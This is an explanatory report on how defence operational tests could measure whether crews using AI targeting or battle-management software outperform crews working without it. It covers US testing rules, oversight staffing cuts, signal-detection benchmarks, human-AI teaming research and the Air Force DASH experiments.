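# Measuring whether a human-AI team outperforms the human alone in defence operational tests

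## What an operational test is and what it measures

In an operational test, ordinary troops try out military equipment under conditions as close to combat as safety and money allow, before a government buys it in quantity. The purpose is to learn whether a unit with the equipment can carry out its mission. Armed forces test aircraft, ships, vehicles and software this way, and some of this equipment now includes artificial intelligence, such as a program that picks out vehicles in drone video.

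Such a program often does only part of the job, and a person then acts on its output or ignores it. Anyone deciding whether to pay for the program will want to know whether a crew does better with it than the same crew would without it, and how much of the difference comes from the algorithm and how much from, say, extra training or a sharper screen. The standard operational test doesn't measure either, even though it puts real crews in front of realistic problems, because it was designed for a different purpose. This section starts with the American rules because most of the public record is American.

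### From the specification to the mission

Developmental testing comes before operational testing. Engineers, often the manufacturer's own, measure the equipment against its specification, such as whether a radar detects an object of a given size at a given range or whether an engine starts at minus thirty degrees. They control the test conditions so that they can find out why a measurement falls short.

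Operational testers give up much of that control. The US Department of Defense's policy on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), requires them to use typical military users and equipment that matches what the forces will receive. Conditions must resemble combat, including extreme weather, an opposing force, cyberattack, jammed or crowded radio frequencies, and legal limits on which frequencies and airspace the unit may use. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment. This rule matters a lot for an AI component, because an engineer who will not be in the vehicle during a war cannot sit beside the crew during the trial and adjust the detection threshold.

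The Department of Defense's rules for writing test plans, *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), also cover both kinds of testing. Before a major programme enters full engineering development, its planners must list the tests that will show compliance with contractual and technical requirements, and the tests that will show whether the system works in operations. A system can meet its contractual requirements and still work poorly in operations. Suppose software draws boxes around possible enemy vehicles on a tank gunner's display. The contract requires it to find 90% of the vehicles, and it finds 95% on recorded footage. In the tank, the gunner is also listening to two radios, the boxes cover what he wants to look at, and he has learned to ignore them after a week of false alarms on sun-warmed rocks. The developmental test accurately measured how well the software finds vehicles in footage, but not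 how well the gunner performs with it.

The verdict of an operational test has two main parts. *Operational effectiveness* is how well a unit with the system can carry out its missions while an enemy interferes. *Operational suitability* is whether the system "can be placed and sustained satisfactorily in field use." This depends on how often it breaks, whether the unit's own mechanics can fix it, and how many people and how much training it needs. A radio that works very well for six hours but then needs a factory technician is effective during those hours but not suitable. Testers must also consider survivability and lethality, for which the department runs separate live-fire tests.

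American practice divides operational testing into five kinds of event, and only some of them are full field trials with crews.

| Event | When it happens | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Early operational assessment | While engineers are still maturing the technology; can rest on documents, models and early test data | The programme manager's view of the risks |
| Operational assessment | Before production or fielding, sometimes more than once | Interim decisions, or early fielding for a particular theatre |
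| Initial operational test and evaluation | On production-representative equipment, in dedicated field tests | Full-rate production, or full deployment of software |
| Follow-on operational test and evaluation | After fielding | Whether modifications, new threats or falling performance have changed the verdict |
| Operational demonstration | On the fast-track "middle tier" route | Initial production, and the move to another route or into service |

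### Who runs the tests, and what must happen before full production

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's central testing office, but it does not run operational tests itself. Congress set it up in 1983 after embarrassments that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns on the subject.

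Each military department has its own operational test agency, which plans and conducts operational tests. The agency answers to the head of its service, not to the manager of the programme under test. The programme manager supplies the budget, the test articles and access to the developer's data. DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees. Testing of those programmes cannot begin until DOT&E has approved the plan, and the testers need its agreement to change the plan later. If they lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. DOT&E staff then analyse the data separately from the agency and report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. For a programme not on the list, the test strategy goes to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the programme moves to its next stage and who is not an independent tester.

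The main legal requirement applies at the end of low-rate initial production, the small first batch that supplies equipment for testing and gets the factory going. Relying on Title 10 of the United States Code, the Department of Defense bars a major programme from going beyond this stage until DOT&E has delivered its report on the initial operational test. The decision authority considers the report alongside the live-fire results and the state of manufacturing, and may approve full production even if the system did poorly in the test. Other routes have lighter rules. A middle-tier programme can reach an initial production decision on the basis of an operational demonstration, although the demonstration must meet the standard of an initial operational test if the equipment is going straight into service.

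### One result for crew and equipment together

The department defines effectiveness in terms of "the unit equipped with the system", so an operational test evaluates a tank platoon with its tanks, or a radar crew with its radar. This is sensible if the purpose is to decide whether to buy the tank, because a gunsight is of no use in war if platoons can't operate it. But an ordinary operational test yields one combined result, with no separate figure for any part, human or machine.

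When crews using the gunner's display destroy 14 of 20 targets, that figure doesn't show how much the AI contributed. If the same crews would have destroyed 9 with their ordinary sights, the AI added five. If they would have destroyed 14 anyway, it made no difference, and if 16, it reduced their total by two. The test result is the same in all three cases. A formal requirement of 12 would not distinguish these cases either, because the system would pass each time, even when the AI made the crews worse.

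To tell these cases apart the tester needs a second condition, and with it some vocabulary from experimental design. Each condition that a trial compares is an *arm*. In the *aided arm* crews work with the AI component; in the *unaided arm* they work without it, using whatever equipment they would otherwise have. One execution of a test scenario by one crew in one arm is a *run*. A *factor* is anything the tester varies on purpose, such as the time of day, and its *levels* are the values it takes, such as day and night. The outcome the tester records, here the number of targets destroyed, is the *response*. (In Manual 5000.100 the department gives factors and levels as examples of response variables, which mixes up what a tester sets with what a tester measures.)

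A tester judges the new system against a *baseline*, a word with two meanings. In Pentagon paperwork, an "acquisition program baseline" is a document that sets a programme's targets for cost, schedule and performance. Meeting those targets shows that the system is as good as someone promised. In an experiment, the baseline is how well real crews do the same tasks without the new component, and only a comparison with this kind of baseline can show an improvement.

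It is tempting to leave out the unaided arm, largely because it doubles the number of runs. Suppose a tester wants to cover day and night, with and without jamming, and do three runs for each combination. That takes 12 runs. Adding an unaided arm under the same conditions brings the total to 24, and each run needs fuel, range time, an opposing force and a crew. A programme manager who only has to show that the system meets its requirement has no strong reason to pay for the extra 12.

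### What testers must find out about people and AI

For equipment that contains AI, testers also work under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). (Instruction 5000.98 refers to it by a different number, 5000.97.) The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and leaves out generative AI. Much of it concerns data; for instance, testers must keep an independent set of test cases that the developers never see. A fair amount also concerns the people who use the system.

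Every test strategy must contain a "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", but this one-line requirement does not describe what the strategy should contain. A separate list sets out what testers must evaluate. It includes how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when the system operates outside the conditions its designers expected, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Testers must also evaluate usability, users' confidence in the system, the quality of the instructions, and the effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming, though the list does not define this last item.

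These questions are useful because a gunner who knows that the program misses vehicles under camouflage nets will search the treeline himself, while one who doesn't know may stop searching. But the answers only describe how well the crew understands the machine. A crew could predict its every failure and still shoot no better than with plain optics. The department places the user's workload, situational awareness and trust under suitability in Manual 5000.100. That seems about right, because these measures help explain a mission result but cannot replace it.

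The provision in Manual 5000.101 closest to the buyer's question concerns the AI model's contribution to effectiveness, but it makes evaluating that contribution optional. Testing *may* include matching the model's capabilities to operational requirements to support such an evaluation, and *may* include testing the model as a standalone component. It *must* include an evaluation of the model within the larger system, including its interaction with the other components and with the human-machine team. An operational tester would naturally emphasise the integrated system in this way.

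A tester who follows these procedures can end up with the model's score on a set of test cases and the mission result of crew and machine together, but no mission result for the crew alone, because the procedures do not specify an unaided arm. The model's score covers the measures that the test strategy has to include: accuracy, precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of real targets that it finds). Subtracting this score from the team's result would not give the crew's unaided result, because a recall of 95% on recorded images and a score of 14 targets out of 20 on a range are in different units and come from different cases. The manual does mention one comparative method, differential testing, but it compares the outputs of similar pieces of software and involves no crews.

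The Department of Defense's general rules do not require a baseline arm either. Instruction 5000.98 calls for comparing the system's performance with its requirements. Manual 5000.100 tells planners to compare the new system with any older one it is related to, but only as part of the system description, where a paragraph about new features would be enough. The guidance for software programmes comes closest to requiring a baseline arm. Planners must identify the older systems that the software replaces, say which of them will still be running when the first usable version comes out, and state whether testers will try old and new concurrently, though they may answer no.

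None of this prevents a good comparison. Planners must describe the system's configuration in each test event, the factors and levels, the number of runs and, where appropriate, the statistical power (the chance that the test will detect a difference of a given size if one exists). "AI on" and "AI off" could be two levels of a factor, and some programmes have run trials with and without a particular subsystem, though those subsystems contained no AI. DOT&E judges whether test plans are adequate, so for a programme on its oversight list it could presumably refuse to approve a plan that had no runs without the AI. A comparison therefore depends on someone wanting one and having the authority to require it.

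All three documents took effect on 9 December 2024. The Pentagon has since reorganised the office that wrote them and moved the AI office they assign duties to, so a tester should check the department's directives website for later versions before relying on the wording.

### The capacity to test in late 2026

DOT&E is the office best placed to insist on this, but it has far fewer staff to do so than it used to. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, released the fullest account of what followed, *Weapon Systems Testing*, on 30 June 2026.

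Before the order, DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian posts (the sum of GAO's figures for its branches). It had 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The recovery was uneven, and the branch for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 posts to 4 and recovered only to 5. Meanwhile, the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 92 (POGO puts it at 99). The list shrank for several reasons, but the load per person still rose, from about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

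The staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO also credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. Its counts of posts and programmes are solid. The fears about consequences come from interviews with people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and they concern a risk, not a weapon that has already failed. But reviewing test plans is these people's job, and an unaided arm is the sort of extra that an overstretched reviewer with no background in the field will let a plan omit.

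In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million specifically to extend its oversight of middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts came the following year. In another review, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the department's testing policies, including that testers help develop acquisition strategies and that users give feedback throughout. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

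Outsiders will also find it harder to see what the remaining tests show. The Pentagon scrapped its public weapons testing reports at the end of August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The department says the cuts at the testing office save money, while critics say they could lead to costly mistakes. POGO has archived copies of the older annual reports and oversight lists because the official ones had become much harder to access.

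Demand for AI testing is growing, but there are few staff. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 on the responsible use of AI in the military. GAO's examples include automatic target recognition and Maven, the system that finds objects in imagery and video. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office issues guidance on testing AI, reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to the department's research and engineering chief. GAO found that the office had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it fix both. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of ten authorised posts for overseeing responsible use, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's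 ambitions*.

The department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. According to GAO's summary, it also directs the department to use metrics that assess the impact of new AI capabilities on the mission. Taken literally, this requires a baseline, because the impact is the difference between what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it.

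## Stating the question: human, algorithm and team

To measure the impact of an AI component, a tester has to decide which scores to compare. In a simple example, a tank's camera has produced 1,000 still images, half of which show an enemy vehicle, and the task is to answer "vehicle" or "no vehicle" for each. H, for human alone, is the share of images that a gunner classifies correctly without the detection software. A, for algorithm alone, is the share that the software classifies correctly when nobody corrects it. T, for team, is the share that the gunner classifies correctly with the software's answers on the display.

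All three scores come from the same images and use the same measure, so a tester can subtract one from another. But A also depends on how readily the software is set to flag something. Designers often set it to flag anything faintly suspicious because they expect the gunner to reject the false alarms. The software would do badly alone at that setting, so measuring A there would make the team look too good. For a fair comparison, A should come from the setting at which the software does best alone.

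### What each comparison is for

| Difference | What it tells you | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift: T minus H | Whether the crew does better with the software than without it | Buying the software for crews who will be there anyway |
| Gain over the better member: T minus the larger of H and A | Whether the combination beats leaving the job to whichever does it best | Combining the two at all, or redesigning how they share the work |
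| T minus A | Whether the person adds anything to the software | Staffing, and judging whether human review does any good |

The team's gain over its better member always equals the smaller of its gain over the gunner alone and its gain over the software alone. If the software outscores the gunner and the team scores between them, the team shows uplift over the gunner but fails the stricter comparison with the better member.

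*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which this happened. The experimenters used the same display, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone got 81%, the AI alone again got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%. The team scored 4 points lower than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, but a buyer who looked only at uplift would conclude that the AI was more useful for that task, because uplift was 14 points for the hotel reviews and 9 for the birds.

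T minus A is positive, meaning the team beats the software, if the gunner corrects more of the software's errors than he adds by overruling it when it was right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a formal theory on counts of this kind and apply it to seven clinical case studies. They found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the algorithm can make people less likely to correct it, so the team loses the corrections that would have put it ahead. If gunners behave like clinicians, improving the software could reduce the gunner's contribution.

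### When uplift is enough

Gain over the better member is useful only to a buyer who could leave the job to the software, which often isn't possible. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the buyer is choosing between a gunner with the software and a gunner without it, and uplift measures the difference between them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept uplift as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) gives the example of a policy that a person must supervise any decision by an AI system to use deadly force. Gain over the better member also can't be measured when the software can't do the whole job alone. A program that draws boxes on a display can be scored on finding vehicles but not on destroying them, because it can't aim or fire.

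Rare but serious errors are another reason to keep a person in the job, even if that person lowers average accuracy. Suppose the software is two points more accurate than the crew overall but labels an ambulance as a rocket launcher once in a thousand images. Plain accuracy counts that error the same as a missed tank. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how serious their consequences are, and on that measure a gunner who recognises the ambulance might easily score higher than the software.

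Even where a person has to decide, the officials who oversee the system should want to see T minus A, since human review is presumably required because it is expected to help. If T and A are identical, the gunner may be approving whatever the software proposes, or he may be fixing some of its errors and adding as many of his own. Telling which requires counting how often he follows the software when it is right and when it is wrong.

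### Measuring detection with d-prime

The percentage of correct answers depends on both how well a gunner can tell vehicles from rocks and how willing he is to say "vehicle". If only 5% of the images contain a vehicle, someone who always answers "no vehicle" gets 95% right without finding any vehicles.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each image as giving the observer a certain amount of evidence for a vehicle. Images with a vehicle give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for "vehicle" and "no vehicle" overlap. The observer answers "vehicle" when the evidence passes some threshold. *D-prime*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A tester calculates it from the hit rate (the share of real vehicles that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of empty images in which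 the observer reports one):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A gunner with 77% hits and 23% false alarms has a d′ of 0.75 − (−0.75), or 1.5. Suppose his commander reprimands him for shooting at rocks, and he becomes more cautious. His hits fall to 50% and his false alarms to 7%. His percentage correct drops from 77 to about 72, but his d′ is still about 1.5, because he can tell vehicles from rocks as well as before.

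A d′ of 0 means guessing and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the measure works equally well for a person, a machine or the two together. A tester needs this to subtract one score from another. The measure requires every case to be clearly a target or clearly not one, so it fits badly when, for example, a burnt-out tank might still have a crew inside.

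### The best that a team could do

D-prime also gives a ceiling for the team. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best detection performance that a group could reach, given how good each member is. For two members who judge independently, the ideal method is to add up their evidence, giving each one a weight in proportion to that member's d′. Write h for the gunner's d′ and a for the software's. In the weighted sum, the centres of the two curves are h² + a² apart, while the standard deviation is only √(h² + a²), because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the benchmark:

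ideal team d′ = √(h² + a²)

Suppose the gunner has a d′ of 1.5, the software has 2.0, and the two together reach 1.9 in a trial. The percentages below assume equal numbers of target and non-target images and a threshold that favours neither answer.

| | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner alone | 1.5 | 77% |
| Software alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Ideal team | 2.5 | 89% |
| Observed team | 1.9 | 83% |

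Uplift is 0.4, or about 6 percentage points. Gain over the better member is −0.1, or about −1 point. The team's efficiency is (1.9/2.5)², or about 0.58, which means it used about 58% of the information that the gunner and the software had between them. The figures are squared because squared d′ values add up, like amounts of information. A gunner who simply copied the software would have had an efficiency of 0.64.

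The benchmark is a little unfair to a gunner whose display shows only a box or no box, because he can't see how strong the software's evidence was. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives an approximate ceiling for this case, √(h² + a² − 0.3ha), taken from earlier work by Meyer and Kuchar. The ceiling for the gunner and his software is 2.3, or 88% correct, and measuring the team against it raises the team's efficiency to 0.67. The approximation assumes that the designer has set the software's threshold to suit the team.

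Both ceilings also assume independence. Among images that really do contain a vehicle, the ones that fool the gunner must be no more likely than the others to fool the software, and the same must hold for the empty images. This is a lot to ask of two observers who look through the same camera, since a good camouflage net may defeat both. If their evidence has a correlation of r, the ceiling becomes

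ideal team d′ = √[(h² + a² − 2rha) / (1 − r²)]

With r at 0.5, the ideal team in the example falls from 2.5 to about 2.1, and the observed team's efficiency rises from 0.58 to 0.83. A crew that seemed to be wasting its software turns out to be using most of what there was to use. With r at 0.75, the ceiling is exactly 2.0, the software's own score, and even a perfect crew gains nothing over it. (Above 0.75 the ceiling rises again, but only for a team that counts the gunner's opinion *against* what he reports, to cancel the error they share. No crew will do this.)

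Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue more generally that when two team members share enough of their errors, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. Their argument doesn't cover a crew that responds to a disagreement by driving forward for a better look.

A tester can check for shared errors if the gunner and the software have judged the same images separately. In the example, the gunner is wrong on about 227 images in 1,000 and the software on about 159. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 36. If both are wrong on 80, the correlation is about 0.5, and the tester should use the lower ceiling.

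### Why a better algorithm may not make a better team

If A predicted T, testers could save a great deal of range time, but researchers have had reasons to doubt this for four decades. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed an operator who monitors a process with the help of an automatic alarm, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best mix of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this setting does not give the best result for the operator and alarm together, because that result depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm. They expected large gains if designers allowed for the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

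Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that maximising an AI's own accuracy can make the team less useful, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will fail. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests as a cheap way to screen systems, and save tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. This division also seems sensible for defence testers, who could use recorded footage to rule out software that does no better than chance before committing a week on the range.

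*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on how people use a good detector. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images had more blue or orange dots, when the chance of each colour was 52 to 48. For some images, they had an automated aid with a d′ of 3. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time, let them practise with it, and told them after every image whether they had answered correctly.

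In the first experiment, people got about 84% right alone and about 90% with the aid. They could have got 93% by copying it. Across all three experiments, the aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average, but the teams fell 0.29 short of the better of the person and the aid, and 1.00 short of ideal pooling. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, so people could have deferred to it when the evidence was strong and overruled it when the evidence was weak. People who saw this number did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". Awarding points for right answers hardly helped either. Bartlett and McCarley favour the explanation that people lean towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. A model in which each person defers to the aid a fixed share of the time fitted the data about equally well.

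The waste seems to grow as aids improve. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people made nearly ideal use of an aid whose accuracy was close to chance and very poor use of a reliable one. In *Leaving money on the table*, the 127 participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If gunners behave the same way, an upgrade that raises A will raise T by less than the pooling formula predicts. Poor use of aids also extends beyond coloured-dot tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports it for security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports it for comparing faces.

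These are laboratory tasks. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had used their aid for less than an hour and had little at stake. A gunner might learn over months of training when to trust his software, or he might learn to ignore it.

### The evidence from hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by putting them on a common scale. The usual scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 counts as medium-sized. The 2024 study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before much of this research involved generative AI. Their follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no experiments with the first.

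| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Comparisons of team with human alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons that also include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Average uplift (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Average gain over the better member (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. For a defence buyer, the conditions that affect this result matter more than the average. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat both members when the human was stronger (g = +0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Teams also fell short mainly in tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), such as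 a gunner deciding whether a target is a tank. In tasks where people wrote or designed something, the average was positive (g = +0.19), but too uncertain to count as a gain.

In the 2026 analysis, teams did better by both measures when the human and the AI divided the work than when they did not. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

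Fewer than one in ten of the 2026 comparisons included the AI's own score, so most could show only uplift. A defence tester has less excuse for omitting that score, because running software over recorded images costs little compared with having a crew examine them.

Both analyses mix very different tasks, and in both the uplift figure may be too high, because the smaller experiments tended to find larger effects. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. I² (the share of variation that chance does not explain) was above 90% for every average in the table, so none of these averages can reliably predict the effect of a particular gunsight.

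Some of the negative gain may also be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two uncertain scores has probably benefited from luck. Suppose the gunner and the software would each score 80% in the long run, and a small trial measures each with an independent standard error of 4 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 82%, so a team that would also score 80% in the long run will appear, on average, about 2 points worse. A larger trial reduces this bias.

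The most direct criticism of the 2024 result concerns participants' lack of practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind that result and found that a typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. The team's average gain over the better of the human or AI alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

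None of those studies deliberately varied feedback, so the comparison can't show that feedback caused the difference. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got feedback on every image and still did worse than their aid. But crews in a military trial should at least have had enough training with feedback to learn where the software fails, because otherwise the trial may mostly measure their inexperience.

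A human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI alone, even when the human already has help from a conventional algorithm. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. In the "human-only" condition, they had recommendations from standard inventory software, much as a gunner without AI still has ordinary sights. People who also had advice from a large language model scored 0.534, about 10% above the better of the human-only and AI-only conditions, which scored 0.484. The result was clear, but it came from only three versions of one problem.

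### Changing only the human's role

The three scores treat "the team" as one thing, although the same gunner and software can work together in many ways. The software might propose targets for the gunner to approve, or the gunner might choose targets while the software warns him about mistakes. Singh and Szajnfarber studied the effect of such choices by simulating a vehicle crossing a mined road network. A drone films the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not, and one of them picks the next road. The AI is faster than the human, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the human's is steadier.

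Singh and Szajnfarber held technical performance constant and varied only the human's role. In one version, the human and the AI split the classification work by terrain, each taking the terrain it classified better. In another, the AI classified everything and passed low-confidence cases to the human. In a third, the human classified, and the AI intervened only when its classification differed and its confidence was at least 10 percentage points higher. They measured journey time, bombs hit and classification errors, and compared each version with a human alone and an AI alone.

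The human's role changed the results significantly, and some combinations fell outside the range between human-only and AI-only performance. The best arrangement also depended on the environment. Enlarging the map while keeping bomb density and confidence levels the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

The human in the study was simulated and followed rules that the researchers wrote, including one that made him more willing to accept the AI's answers after each correct one and warier after a bomb. Statistical significance also means less in a simulation, because researchers can easily add runs until any difference becomes significant. So testers can't use the study to estimate how much a real crew's score would change. It does show that H and A together don't determine T, even when the software stays the same. A trial in which gunners approve the software's targets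 therefore provides little evidence about using the same software to check targets that the gunners have picked.

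## Choosing what to compare

A tester who wants H, T and A needs results from an unaided arm, an aided arm and the software alone. The tester can score the software without a crew by giving it the inputs that the crews faced and grading its output. This works only if the inputs don't depend on what a crew did. For example, a crew and the software can both work through the same list of target reports. In a running battle, what a crew faces depends on what it did earlier, so there is no fixed set of cases to score.

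Without the unaided arm, a trial can show that gunners fix some of the software's mistakes, but not that they shoot better with it than without it. Without the algorithm-alone score, a disappointing uplift could mean that the software gave bad advice or that the gunners ignored good advice, and these problems have different remedies. Without the aided arm, the trial only compares people with a machine. That comparison might help someone decide whether to automate the job, but it is a poor guide to how a crew will perform with the machine, since people with a good aid often do worse than the aid does alone, as Bartlett and McCarley found.

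*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) describes a spill-containment experiment that had all the core arms. In the human-only arm, three experts managed the incident with shared spreadsheets, static maps and a text chat. In the AI-only arm, five agents managed it by themselves once the human commander had set the goal. The experiment also had two aided arms. In one, the agents wrote a complete plan that the commander could only accept or reject, and they had to start again after a rejection. In the other, the experts and agents worked together in a shared workspace. Running both aided arms was sensible, because a bad result under accept-or-reject might be caused by that arrangement and not by the agents. The human-only arm is a weaker part of the design, because its experts lacked the full team's purpose-built workspace, and a better workspace might have helped them without any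 AI.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come close to running all the core arms with military crews. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week events for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. At each early event, software teams built AI tools to help with one decision from an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management.

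These are experiments, not formal operational tests. Companies write much of the software during the event, often sitting beside the operators, and the Air Force uses what it learns to write requirements for software it may buy later. "We're not professional scientists," Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, though he added that his team was trying to follow the scientific method. It would be unfair to fault DASH for lacking the controls of an operational test, but officials have published its numbers as evidence of what AI does for crews, so it matters which scores those numbers compare.

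The first event, in April 2025, shows how easily the scores get mixed up. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. This compares H with T, although the operators had also had more practice by the time they got the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reported that the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold, which is a team result. In the same sentence, the colonel in charge said that the *software* responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, which are algorithm-alone scores. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’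 in Air Force experiment* then reported that the tools had doubled the number of dilemmas that humans could address, presenting an algorithm-alone score as a team score.

### DASH 2: a team experiment with machine results

DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Air Force's call for proposals, which BidNet Direct reposted, asked how fast and how accurately the human-machine team could decide, how many opportunities it missed, and how confident the operator was in its answer. So the Air Force set out to measure T. The final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under its new name.)

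Most of the published figures, however, describe the software, and they are inconsistent. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, gave one set in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave another in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). An airman who took part also described the unaided run in the DefenseScoop article.

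| | Department of War | The War Zone (General Claude) | DefenseScoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's time | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds | Not given |
| People's time | Not given | About 16 minutes | About 10 minutes (the airman) |
| Speed-up | Not given | 120-fold, from his two times | 16-fold (Ohlund) |
| Options, software against people | 30 times more | 10 against 3 | 30 times more (Ohlund) |
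| Quality | Accuracy on par with people | Options not always completely viable | Error rates similar to people's (Ohlund) |

General Claude's 16 minutes against 8 seconds is a 120-fold difference, so Ohlund's "sixteen-fold" must describe something else, unless somebody confused 16 minutes with 16 times. The option counts are just as hard to reconcile. Ohlund said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If that was 30 times the human output, people produced about 10 per problem, but General Claude said they produced three. He may have been counting a shortlist or describing a different tool. No account explains the gap, so none of these ratios is safe to quote on its own.

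The number of options is also not a good response to measure. General Claude warned that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that matches an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. In one company's case, about 70% of the recommendations were valid. Ohlund predicted that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options contains 90 bad ones, and a battle manager with one target needs only one good option. The software did rank its options, which helps if the bad ones end up at the bottom. A buyer needs to know whether the crew's final choice would have worked and how long the crew took to make it.

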